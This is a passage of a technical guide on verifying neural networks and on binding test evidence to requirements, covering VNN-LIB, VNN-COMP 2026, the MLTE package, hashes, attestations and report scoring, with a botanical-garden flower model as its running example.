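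One remedy is to split the region. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the calculated upper limit is 0.5, and if *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.6. Together, these limits prove the requirement. Many verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, combine splitting with bounds that account for how values depend on one another. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every requirement it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true requirement as true. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete. When a verifier runs out of time or returns "unknown", the result is undecided. More computing time or a better method might settle it, but collecting more photographs would not.

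### VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the standard language for giving such problems to verifiers. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the current version in December 2025. A file, called a query, gives the VNN-LIB version, declares one or more networks with their inputs and outputs, and then lists assertions about them. Apart from the version line, the query for "*y* is at most 2.5" looks like this:

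```
(declare-network neuron
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.3))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

`X[0]` is *a*, `X[1]` is *b*, and the numbers in square brackets after `real` give the number of values. The last line negates the requirement because a verifier searches for a counterexample, a single input that makes all the assertions true. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the requirement holds. If one exists, the query is satisfiable ("sat") and the requirement fails.

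For local robustness, the last assertion is that some other class scores at least as high as the original one. With ten classes, it joins nine comparisons with `or`.

A typing mistake can also produce a false pass. If someone swaps the limits on *a*, the query requires *a* to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. No input qualifies, so the answer is "unsat" whatever the network does. To catch this, a team can remove the assertion about the output and run the query again. The answer should then be "sat".

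According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers of verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Version 2.0 defines the grammar and meaning of queries exactly, and a query can compare several networks, such as a compressed model and the original. The query refers to each network by a name, which the user connects to a model file when running the verifier. A team can therefore reuse the query after retraining, but the query alone doesn't show which model passed.

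These files get long. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and setting a lower and an upper limit for each takes more than 300,000 assertions, so people generate the files with software.

### From metres to network inputs

Apart from their length, queries are hard to read because people state requirements in terms such as metres, while a network works with rescaled numbers that have no units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap. In their language, *Vehicle*, people write the requirement in human terms along with the conversion, and a compiler produces the queries.

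Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The car is pushed sideways by a crosswind whose speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. A network receives the current reading *s* and the previous reading *r*, and returns a change *c* in the car's sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road.

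Daggitt and colleagues turn this into a requirement on the network alone. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, *c* + 2*s* − *r* must stay strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The 1.25 limit comes from the rest of the system. In their model, the car's next position equals *c* + 2*s* − *r* plus the change in wind and some sensor error. The wind can add up to 1 metre. The sensor error can add up to 0.75, because the error in *s* counts twice and the error in *r* once. Subtracting both from the 3 metres between the centre and edge of the road leaves 1.25. This is therefore a system-derived requirement, and a narrower road or a less accurate sensor would require a new limit.

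The software adds 4 to each reading in metres and divides by 8 before passing it to the network, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the converted readings, the network breaks the requirement when *c* + 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. An engineer who knows the road would have trouble spotting a mistake in that condition, but the Vehicle file keeps the original numbers, 3.25 and 1.25.

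Vehicle sends the two cases to a verifier called Marabou and converts any counterexample back into metres. It can also turn the requirement into a training objective, although training on that objective doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the requirement. Vehicle then passes the verification result to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, which Daggitt and colleagues used to prove that the car stays on the road. Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, a short code computed from its contents, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

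The example is a toy, as its developers acknowledge, and Vehicle can't prove anything that Marabou can't. But the example shows how to translate a requirement on a whole system into one on a network, then use the proved result in a larger proof.

The CAISAR platform translates specifications from one language for nine verification tools, so a team can try another verifier without rewriting its requirements. A team can specify, for instance, that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125 on any list of five inputs between 0 and 1. Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap, while Alberti and colleagues say it bridges the gap. They seem to have different tasks in mind. A CAISAR specification can include calculations on a network's inputs and outputs, which the platform adds to the network before calling a verifier. Vehicle also carries the verification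 result into a proof about the surrounding system.

### What current verifiers can prove

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best evidence of what verifiers can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a query and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It ran on a rented server with one graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 cases solved.

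The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of cases. Parameters are a network's adjustable internal numbers.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per case | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
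| Images in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all its cases, some of which changed only one pixel. The transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the team that proposed them had removed the easy cases. These transformers are also far simpler than those in commercial use, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on a ten-class task.

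A team can combine many such proofs into one measurement. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier with 83.5% accuracy on 10,000 test pictures. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was right and stayed right under changes of up to 2/255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, even with 1,000 seconds for each picture. The true share of pictures with this property is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%, so these results can't show whether the classifier meets a requirement of 70%. The proofs cover only these pictures, so a claim about future ones still needs statistical evidence from ordinary testing.

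Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier usually reports a proof only as the word "unsat", which the reader has to trust. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool managed more than 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its proofs may have been correct, but the proposers had excluded most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not expose false proofs. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, had 94.

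The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a specification could require agreement between two independent verifiers, and the evidence should include the names and versions of the tools.

### Real numbers and the deployed program

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers model a network's calculations with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result.

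In the one-neuron network, when *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, double-precision arithmetic gives 2.0999999999999996 for 2*a* − *b* + 1 and 2.1 for 1 + 2*a* − *b*. If *y* must stay below 2.1, this input is a counterexample in the program that uses the second formula but not in the one that uses the first.

A team could protect itself by proving a stricter limit than it needs, but this works only if the margin is larger than the rounding error. Rounding error is usually tiny, but it can be large. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but double precision can return 0 because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. A network containing a calculation like this could violate a proved limit by a large amount.

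VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the choice explicit. If a query declares its numbers as `float32`, the verifier must account for that floating-point format. The type `real` in the query above lets the verifier ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may then be wrong for the program in use. This compromise is reasonable because the alternative was to exclude many existing verifiers, but a report should show which type the query used.

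The same problem arises when VNN-COMP's organisers judge counterexamples. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points. Its answer doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof, so two verifiers can give opposite answers to the same query without either losing points.

### Properties that have no formula

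The car example works because engineers can describe safe steering in metres. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is hard to apply to computer vision or language, which "defy clearly defined correctness criteria". A carmaker that wants a network to recognise pedestrians, for example, has no formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs would require a definition of a leg in pixels, which is no easier to write. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that every array of colour values is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. A formula that begins "for every image of a street" therefore refers to a set that nobody can define. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), developers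 instead convey the properties they want implicitly, through the training data and the network's design.

The argument is right about complete specifications of perception, but partial ones are still possible, and the usual choice is local robustness. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) attributes its popularity to the fact that it doesn't require describing a set of images. Its drawback is that invisible changes to single pixels may have little to do with the failures a team expects.

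A team can sometimes write a formula for the failure itself. The botanical garden's devices occasionally lose a colour channel. Suppose the fault can also weaken the red channel by an unknown amount. If a photograph has colour values (*R*, *G*, *B*), the faulty version is (*tR*, *G*, *B*), where *t* lies between 0 and 1. The team can require the model to give the same answer for every *t*. Because only one number varies, this should be much easier to prove than a requirement that lets thousands of pixels change independently. The formula still doesn't define a rose, since it starts from a photograph that a botanist has labelled.

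Other specifications use data or another program to define concepts that are difficult to express in a formula. CAISAR can apply a formula to every example in a dataset. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the proof, so that "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws when given a pedestrian's position. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network trained to recognise stop signs. The requirement is then roughly that the driving network must brake whenever the second network detects a stop sign.

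These proofs are feasible. One VNN-COMP task uses a network that draws a car at a chosen distance, and the verifier has to show that another network estimates the distance correctly. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cases. But any fault in the source of the definition carries over to the proof. If a network used to define stop signs misses those covered in snow, the formula places no requirement on the driving network when one appears. The team therefore has to test the defining network in the ordinary way, so part of the original problem remains.

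A third option is to accept a probability instead of a proof. Two tools in VNN-COMP, NNV and n2v, do this with conformal prediction, which scales better to large networks than proof does. In the simplest version, a tester draws 999 random inputs from the region and records the largest output. The chance that another random input gives a larger output is at most 1 in 1,000. This may be enough for accidental noise if real noise resembles the random inputs. It offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare input that fails.

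SobolBox, another competitor, returns "unsat" when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, so a report shouldn't present this kind of evidence as proof. SobolBox returned answers for all 21 cases in the car-drawing task, and two were wrong, apparently because it had missed counterexamples that other tools found.

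## Linking stored evidence to a requirement

Evidence can be an accuracy figure, a verifier's "unsat" result or a highlighted photograph. A stored file that contains only `0.92` is useless to anyone who doesn't know which requirement it is evidence for, or which model and photographs it came from. The binding records these facts. MLTE binds evidence to a requirement through a short text identifier. MLTE's source code is public, so anyone can check how much that identifier guarantees.

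### From a test case to a stored result

In the 2023 design by Maffey and colleagues, a Spec contained properties, and measurements produced results. In the current package, a `TestSuite` contains `TestCase` objects, and measurements produce `Evidence`. `Result` now means the verdict on a piece of evidence. A test case is narrower than a property, since a team may need several tests for one property.

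Suppose the garden's team is testing version 1.3 of the flower model, which must identify at least 90% of photographs correctly in every section. A developer could write:

```
set_context("flower-model", "1.3")

case = TestCase(
    identifier="section accuracy",
    goal="Visitors get good answers in every section",
    quality_scenarios=["flower-01"],
    measurement=ExternalMeasurement(
        output_evidence_type=Real,
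        function=lowest_section_accuracy,
    ),
    validator=Real.greater_or_equal_to(0.9),
)
```

| Part | In the example | What MLTE stores |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | `flower-model`, `1.3` | two strings that determine where the files go |
| Identifier | `section accuracy` | the string that links evidence to this test case |
| Scenarios | `flower-01` | identifiers of scenarios on the Negotiation Card |
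| Measurement (optional) | `lowest_section_accuracy` | the names of the measurement class, the evidence type and the function |
| Evidence type | `Real` | the name of the type, the value and, if given, its unit |
| Validator | at least 0.9 | the pass condition as code and as text, with its threshold |

The example in MLTE's user guide passes the scenarios as `qas_list`, their name in the stored files. But the constructor in MLTE's *test_case* source file accepts them only as `quality_scenarios`, so a developer who copies the example will get an error.

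When the developer calls `measure` on the test case, MLTE runs the function on the model and photographs she passes in and wraps the returned number in a `Real`. MLTE's *model* file for evidence defines five other types: integers, strings, arrays, images, and "opaque" dictionaries for everything else. The evidence's metadata consists of the test case's identifier and a description of the measurement.

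A team can leave the measurement out of the test case and define it later. The developer then retypes the identifier when creating the measurement. According to a comment in the guide's example, it must match the identifier in the suite.

The developer then saves the evidence to an artifact store, which can be the computer's memory, a folder of JSON files, a database, or another MLTE server. MLTE adds the time and the current user's name to the saved evidence. If the store has no version 1.3 of the flower model, MLTE raises an error unless the developer has asked it to create one. This error catches some typing mistakes.

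Each stored item has an identifier that is unique for its type within one version of a model, according to MLTE's *artifact* source file. The *artifact* file for evidence builds an evidence item's identifier from the test case's identifier, so the store can hold only one piece of evidence per test case and model version.

Finally, a `TestSuiteValidator` loads the suite and all the evidence for the current model version, matches them by identifier, and applies each pass condition. The evidence for `section accuracy` is 0.92, so its result is `Success`. The other possible results are `Failure` and `Info`.

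### Checks during validation

If a test case with an automatic condition has no evidence, MLTE's *test_suite_validator* stops with an error and produces no results for the other test cases either. This strictness prevents a team from overlooking a test that nobody has run.

A pass condition in MLTE must return true or false, so it cannot record an undecided result. A team that wants to use confidence intervals has to decide in advance whether an interval from 87% to 95% counts as a pass or a fail.

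Two pieces of evidence with the same identifier also cause an error. A single load from the store can't cause this, because the store holds only one piece of evidence per test case. The error occurs when a developer adds evidence from two runs by hand, or makes the harmless mistake of calling `load_and_validate` twice on the same validator object.

The rule on missing evidence does not apply to cases that need human judgement. For the app's highlighted petals, a developer would write a validator with a message but no condition, such as "A botanist should check the highlighted areas". MLTE then returns `Info` with that message, even if the store contains no highlighted pictures. The stored result has no field for the botanist's conclusion, so it does not show whether anybody checked the pictures.

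A test case can also lack a validator, since MLTE's *model* file for test suites makes this field optional. Validation then stops with an error, even if there is evidence.

MLTE ignores evidence that matches no test case, which is its weakest rule. If the flower model fails the blur test and somebody deletes that test case from the suite, the failing evidence stays in the store, but validation succeeds without a warning. A better rule would list the unmatched evidence in the results and let a person decide whether it matters.

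MLTE's *model* file for results includes a full copy of the suite that the validator used, so someone who compares last month's results with this month's can still see that the blur test has been deleted. The copy also protects old results from later changes. If the team lowers the limit from 0.9 to 0.85 in June, the results from May will still contain 0.9.

The evidence gets less protection. Each pass or fail result includes the evidence as text, which the code in MLTE's *validator* source file cuts off at 300 characters. An `Info` result includes only the metadata. The 300-character limit leaves enough room for a single number such as 0.92, but not for a list of 1,000 answers. If someone later overwrites that list, nobody can recalculate the old result.

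### The condition as code and as text

MLTE's *model* file for validators stores each pass condition twice. One copy is a string that the Python library dill produces from the comparison function, and software can turn it back into a working function. The other is the function's source code as ordinary text.

With the executable copy, a program can apply the same condition months later without the notebook where the developer wrote it. But people can't read the copy, and it may stop working because Python's compiled code changes between versions.

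The readable copy lets a product owner or an auditor see what the condition compares, and lets a developer rebuild the condition if the executable copy no longer loads. Source code often refers to a limit by a variable name, as in `value >= threshold`, without showing the number. MLTE also stores a list of the thresholds "for auditing purposes".

These records can differ. When MLTE loads a suite, it runs the executable copy and generates new text from it without comparing that text with the stored version. It takes the list of thresholds from the file unchanged. If someone changes the threshold in the file to 0.9 while the executable copy still compares values with 0.8, a model that scores 0.85 will pass, and the results will give the threshold as 0.9.

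The executable copy is also a security risk, because loading a dill string can run any code its author put there. An auditor who opens a supplier's test suite in MLTE may be running the supplier's code on their own computer. It is safer to read the text first and then load the suite on an isolated machine. A simple condition such as "at least 0.9" would be safer stored as plain fields for the measurement name, comparison sign and number, though more complicated conditions would still need code.

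### What the link guarantees

MLTE uses the identifier to choose which condition to apply to a value, but the identifier doesn't record where the value came from. According to the user guide, the model's name and version can be any string. MLTE's *model* file for artifacts gives every stored item a header with its identifier, type, time, creator and level (model or version). Neither the header nor the body of the evidence has a field for a fingerprint of the model or the test data.

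Validation also doesn't check that evidence came from the declared measurement. MLTE checks that the evidence has the type the condition expects, so a string can't be used in place of a number. It then applies the condition and copies the metadata into the result. It never compares the measurement named in the metadata with the one named in the test case. Both names are in the stored results, so a team could write a short script to compare them.

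That script would need a rule for values from outside MLTE. If an `ExternalMeasurement` has no function, MLTE's *external_measurement* code wraps whatever value the developer supplies. She can type in 0.97 without running a test and get valid evidence. The *import_measurement* code loads its data from a JSON file. These features are useful because many tests run in other programs or on other machines. The metadata for a typed-in value doesn't include a function name, so a careful reader can tell it from a value that a function returned.

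The link can fail in several ways without anyone intending to deceive.

The first is a swapped model. Suppose version 1.3 scores 0.92 on section accuracy but needs 260 MB of memory, over the 200 MB limit. A developer compresses the model, saves it under the same version number, and repeats only the memory test, which now gives 150 MB. The store contains 0.92 and 150 MB, so both requirements pass. But the compressed model's accuracy has fallen to 0.84, which is too low to pass. MLTE has combined results from two models, neither of which meets both requirements.

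Test data can change in the same way. Suppose the model gets 170 of 200 succulent photographs right, or 85%. A colleague then removes 20 pictures that look too blurred to use, 18 of which the model had got wrong. The score is now 168 out of 180, or 93%. The folder is still called `garden-photos-v1`, and the evidence looks the same except for the higher score.

A measurement function's code can change while its name stays the same. MLTE stores the pass condition as code but the measurement only as a name, such as `garden_tests.lowest_section_accuracy`. When it reloads the suite, it looks up the function with that name and uses whatever code it finds. If somebody has rewritten the function to pool all the photographs, the earlier test set of 800 roses and 200 succulents gives 0.92 instead of 0.80, but the metadata is identical. Storing the function as code would help only partly, because a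 measurement usually calls other functions and libraries that can change too.

The last failure is saving only the best run. The model with a true accuracy of 88% had a 23% chance of passing one test of 200 photographs. If a developer tests it on five fresh sets of that size, it has about a 73% chance of passing at least once, and she can save only the passing score.

MLTE's *store_session* code blocks a second save under the same identifier unless the developer sets the `force` option, which replaces the old evidence. The guide's example sets `force` every time. This is convenient in a notebook, where developers often rerun the same lines, but it erases the history. Even without `force`, the history can still be incomplete, because the developer can look at each value before deciding whether to save it. MLTE's server also lets users delete stored items.

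The MLTE guide encourages teams to repeat their early tests until the model exceeds its thresholds. This is reasonable when the model improves between tests, but the store shows only the final success, so a reader can't tell how many attempts it took.

### Stronger bindings

Several techniques can strengthen the link, and teams can combine them.

| Technique | What it adds to the evidence | What it protects against |
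|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | fingerprints of the model, data and test code | swapped models, changed data and changed functions, if the fingerprints are honest |
| Signed attestation | a signature from whoever ran the test | later edits, and evidence from people with no authority to test |
| Log of every run | a history that nobody can shorten unnoticed | saving only the best run |
| Trusted hardware | a signature from the processor that ran the test | invented values, if the hardware is secure |
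| Cryptographic proof | a proof that the calculation took place | invented values, without trusting the hardware |

### Content hashes

A hash, like the one Vehicle stores for a network file, is a short code that can identify a file of any size. SHA-256, the most common hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing a single pixel in a photograph gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one.

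Evidence for the flower model could include three of them:

```
test_case: section accuracy
value: 0.92
model_sha256: 9f2c...
test_data_sha256: 41ab...
test_code_sha256: c07e...
```

The team can write the hashes of the data and code into the specification before testing begins. A program then rejects the evidence if the colleague has removed 20 photographs or somebody has rewritten the function. The team can't specify the model's hash in advance because the model doesn't exist yet. Before a release, the release program calculates the model's hash and checks that every piece of evidence contains that hash. In the compression example, the accuracy evidence and the memory evidence would contain different model hashes, so the program would stop the release.

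A team can add file hashes to MLTE without changing its file format. MLTE's *model* file for measurements includes a dictionary for additional text. A developer could write a measurement class that hashes the files and stores the hashes in that dictionary, then write a script that checks them at validation.

Hashing only a model's weights (its internal numbers) is not enough. The flower model returns a list of scores, and a separate file lists which flower each score belongs to. If someone sorts that file alphabetically, the third score might mean "tulip" instead of "rose", even though the weights are unchanged. The hash should therefore cover the whole ML component, including the code that shrinks the photographs. For the test code, a team can hash a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs.

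The version of MLTE belongs in this record too, because the standard header of an evidence file doesn't include it. Evidence files identify their type by the name of a Python class, so a future release that renamed the class couldn't load older files. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists six releases of MLTE between May 2025 and February 2026, and the package has since reached version 2.7.0.

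Hashes can also be too strict. Saving the same model in a different file format changes its hash even if it gives the same answers. The team then has to repeat the tests or keep a record of the conversion. Repeating them is probably better for the flower model, since the tests are quick and conversion sometimes changes a model's answers. The choice is harder for a large language model, whose tests may take days.

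Many teams also use a language model through another company's online service and never receive the model file. They can record only the name and version the company gives them, which are again free text. The company could publish a hash of the model, but its customers would have no file to check against it.

### Signed attestations

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. For example, PyPI lists SHA-256 hashes for both files in MLTE release 2.7.0, so a user can check that a download matches the file on PyPI. But PyPI reports that neither file came with provenance metadata, a verifiable record of how a file was built or published.

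Hashes also don't protect the evidence file. Anyone who can write to the garden's folder can change 0.86 to 0.92 and leave the three hashes as they are.

A digital signature makes this kind of edit detectable. The signer uses a private key to sign a particular file and publishes the matching public key so that anyone can check the signature. If the file changes, the check fails. An attestation is a signed statement, such as "this model passed these tests".

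In-toto is an open format for such statements. Each has a subject, which it identifies by hash, and a predicate, which is the claim about that subject. One of its standard predicates is for test results:

```
subject: flower-model.onnx, sha256 9f2c...
predicate type: test result
predicate:
  result: PASSED
  configuration: garden-tests.yaml, sha256 c07e...
  passed tests: section accuracy, peak memory
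signature: the garden's test server
```

A team can define its own predicate if it wants to include the measured values or the hash of the photographs.

In-toto can also cover a whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a list of the steps and who may carry out each one. For the flower model, the steps might be training, compression, testing and release. The person or program that performs a step signs a record of the hashes of the files it received and those it produced. Verification software then checks that each step started with the files the previous step produced. If the developer compresses the model after the accuracy test, the file for release won't match the file the test received.

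The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a narrower tool for signing models. Large models often consist of dozens of files, so the tool lists the hash of each file and signs the list. Users can then check that they have the complete model the developer signed. This protects against someone swapping the model on its way from the developer to the user, but not against the developer signing the wrong file. The signature contains no test results, but an attestation about a test can refer to the same hashes.

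CycloneDX is a standard format for listing software components. Since version 1.6 (2024), it has also covered attestations, which link a requirement to one or more claims and each claim to its evidence. The format also has fields for evidence against a claim, the date on which evidence expires, and the assessor's scores for conformance and confidence. Of the formats described here, it is the closest to a full binding, because in-toto's test results and OpenSSF's signatures have no dedicated field for the requirement. But the requirement is text and the assessor chooses the score. Software can check that a botanist signed the claim that 0.92 is good enough, but it can't test the claim because there is no condition to run. MLTE provides a condition but no signature, so a team could produce the result with MLTE and sign it with CycloneDX.

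IETF's *evp-spec* (2026) is a draft format for test evidence. It would compress related files of any type into one package, let users divide the package by test case, and attach a traceable list of those who attest to the evidence. The June 2026 version expires on 9 December 2026.

How far these signatures can be trusted depends on who holds the key. If the developer signs her own evidence, she can sign a typed-in 0.97 as easily as a measured one. The signature makes her accountable, which may be enough among colleagues, but it doesn't show that the number was measured. A stronger arrangement is to give the key only to a test server. Developers submit a model, and the server calculates the hashes, runs the tests and signs the results. To invent a value, someone would then have to tamper with the server.

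### Recording every run

Even if results must be signed, a team can run a test five times and submit only the best result. To prevent this, the team needs a log that records every run, including failures.

The test server can add an entry to a log when a test starts, before anyone knows the score, and another when it ends. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody deletes the third entry, the hash in the fourth no longer matches the entry before it. A person who controls the server could recalculate all the later hashes, so the server should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, whose copy would not match a rewritten log.

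Suppose the log shows that version 1.3 took the test five times, each time on 200 new photographs, and got 174, 176, 172, 182 and 176 right. The fourth score is 91%, which passes if the condition only compares the measured value with the 90% threshold. Together, the scores are 880 out of 1,000, or 88%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 85.8% to 89.9%. The whole interval is below 90%, so the combined results show that the model fails the requirement.

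The log also supplies the number of verdicts, which is an input to ease.ml/ci's sample-size formula. A team that doesn't record every test can't know whether its test set is still large enough.

However, the log covers only tests run on the server. If the developer has her own copy of the photographs, she can test fifty models on her own computer and submit the one that scores best. The server should therefore hold the only copy. This is inconvenient because developers learn a lot from looking at the photographs a model gets wrong, but they can use a separate set for that.

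### Proof that a test ran

A test server works well when everyone trusts the organisation that runs it. But suppose the garden buys its model from a supplier. The supplier doesn't want to hand over the model before the garden pays, and the garden doesn't want to share its test photographs because the supplier could train on them, so neither will accept a test on the other's computer.

Trusted hardware offers a way around this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The test would work as follows:

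1. The garden and the supplier agree on a test program, and both calculate its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and calculates the program's hash itself.
3. The processor signs this hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Both parties check that it is the program they agreed on.
4. The supplier sends the encrypted model, and the garden sends the encrypted photographs.
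5. The program hashes the model and photographs, runs the test, and returns the score and the hashes in a signed statement.

Neither party can invent a score or change the measurement function. If the supplier delivers a different model later, its hash won't match. The supplier could still run the test ten times and present the best score, unless the program also records every run in a log outside the supplier's control.

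The guarantee holds only if the hardware is secure. In 2025, academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. Someone with such a key can sign a statement about a test that never took place. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a company that tests its own model on its own server is in the best position to carry it out. Running the test on a computer that neither party owns is safer.

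Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a processor. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the garden's photographs and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without disclosing its secret inputs, in this case the weights. The proof might show that the committed model got 188 of the 200 photographs right. The garden can check it on an ordinary computer. The garden should release the photographs only after the supplier has published the commitment, so that the supplier can't prepare the model for the test.

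Unlike a neural-network verifier's proof, a zero-knowledge proof shows only that a particular calculation had a particular outcome.

The main drawback is that producing the proof takes many times as much computing as running the model, so the method suits a small flower classifier much better than a large language model. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the supplier usually has to round the model's weights first. The proof then applies to the rounded model, which may occasionally give a different answer from the one in the app. The supplier can avoid this mismatch by delivering the rounded model.

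Even a perfect proof covers only the model that was tested. When the garden installs the model file on its own devices, it can check the file against the commitment. If the supplier runs the model as an online service, visitors' photographs go to a computer that the garden can't inspect, and the supplier could replace the model after the test. Trusted hardware can also help here if the service runs in a protected area and regularly signs the hash of the model it has loaded.

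## Combining results into a report

The director of the botanical garden has to decide whether version 1.4 of the flower model goes onto the loaned devices. She needs a report that sets the results beside the requirements and describes how the tests were run. A column of passes and fails isn't enough, even if every verdict is soundly linked to its evidence, because "Memory: pass" is useful only if she knows that the test ran on a loaned device with the map open.

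The reader also needs to know which requirements nobody tested. The program that builds the report should therefore start from the specification and look for a result for each requirement. If it goes through the stored results instead, it will leave out every requirement that has no result.

Some failures are acceptable. Perhaps an earlier version took 2.3 seconds to answer, against a limit of 2 seconds, and the head of visitor services accepted this until faster devices arrived. The report should still show a fail, with the name of the person who accepted it, the reason and an end date. Changing it to a pass would make the next reader believe the model answers within 2 seconds. The report should also give the measured value, because accepting 2.3 seconds for one version doesn't mean accepting 3.1 seconds for the next.

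*Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (2026) proposes a table that links legal requirements to controls (safeguards or checks) and to evidence. Each control is marked "pass", "fail" or "incomplete". Exceptions and repairs are separate entries linked to the controls they affect. The paper tries the design only on an illustrative example, which can't show whether auditors would find it useful.

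### Three rules for an overall verdict

The director may also want one answer for the whole model. These are the results for version 1.4, with a weight for each requirement.

| Requirement | Limit | Measured | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in every section | at least 90% | 86% on succulents | fail | 20 |
| Peak memory | at most 200 MB | 150 MB | pass | 20 |
| Response time | at most 2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | pass | 20 |
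| Accuracy lost when a colour channel is missing | at most 5 points | upper bound of 3 points | pass | 20 |
| Accuracy lost to blur | at most 5 points | upper bound of 6 points | undecided | 5 |
| Highlighted petals are useful | botanist's judgement | useful in 27 of 30 pictures | pass | 15 |

The model fails under a rule that every requirement must pass. A failure always shows in the overall result under this rule, but even the least important requirement can block a release. If the team fixed the model's results on succulents, the undecided blur result would still keep the model off the devices. Teams therefore have a reason to leave minor requirements out of the specification.

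A weighted score adds up the weights of the requirements that passed. Version 1.4 scores 75 out of 100. If the pass mark is 70, the garden releases it, and visitors to the succulent garden get a wrong answer for one picture in seven. The score would still be 75 if the model got every succulent wrong, because failing that requirement loses 20 points no matter how large the shortfall. Partial credit would make this worse. Version 1.4 gets 86% of succulents right against a required 90%, so it would receive 19 of the 20 points, for a total of 94.

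With a pass mark of 70, a failure blocks the release on its own only if it removes more than 30 points. At most three requirements can have weights that large. Adding requirements also reduces the effect of each failure. If the team adds two easy requirements worth 20 points each, version 1.4 scores 115 of 140 points, or 82%, without any change to the model.

Booking.com's quality score also lets strengths offset failures, because it averages the gaps across a checklist. A model that completely misses one of 25 attributes and fully meets the rest scores 96. The ML Test Score limits this by taking the lowest of its four group totals, so good monitoring can't make up for poor data. Weighted scores are better suited to tracking a team's progress or ranking models that already meet the essential requirements.

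The remaining rule divides the list into compulsory and optional items. The garden could make accuracy, memory and response time compulsory and let the director decide on the other results. Version 1.4 fails because of the succulents. If version 1.5 fixes them, the director can accept an undecided blur result, since visitors can take another picture, and sign that decision. This is probably the best rule for the garden, but the team has to choose the compulsory items before testing, or it could move any failed item to the optional list. A director with an opening date to meet may also accept everything, though a list of accepted failures would at least let others see that.

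### MLTE's report

Readers of an MLTE report reach the overall verdict themselves. The report contains full copies of the Negotiation Card, the test suite and the test results, with their identifiers, and a list of comments. Readers can see the system's goals and the risks of each kind of mistake beside the results. Later edits to the card don't change the report, because it has its own copy.

A comment is free text, with no field for its author or for the result it concerns. The example in MLTE's user guide is "This model should not be used for nefarious purposes." The head of visitor services could explain an accepted failure in a comment, but software could not reliably list all such failures or find those whose end date has passed. Untested requirements are easier to find, because a short program could list the scenario identifiers on the card that appear in no test case in the suite.

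### OSCAL and its document types

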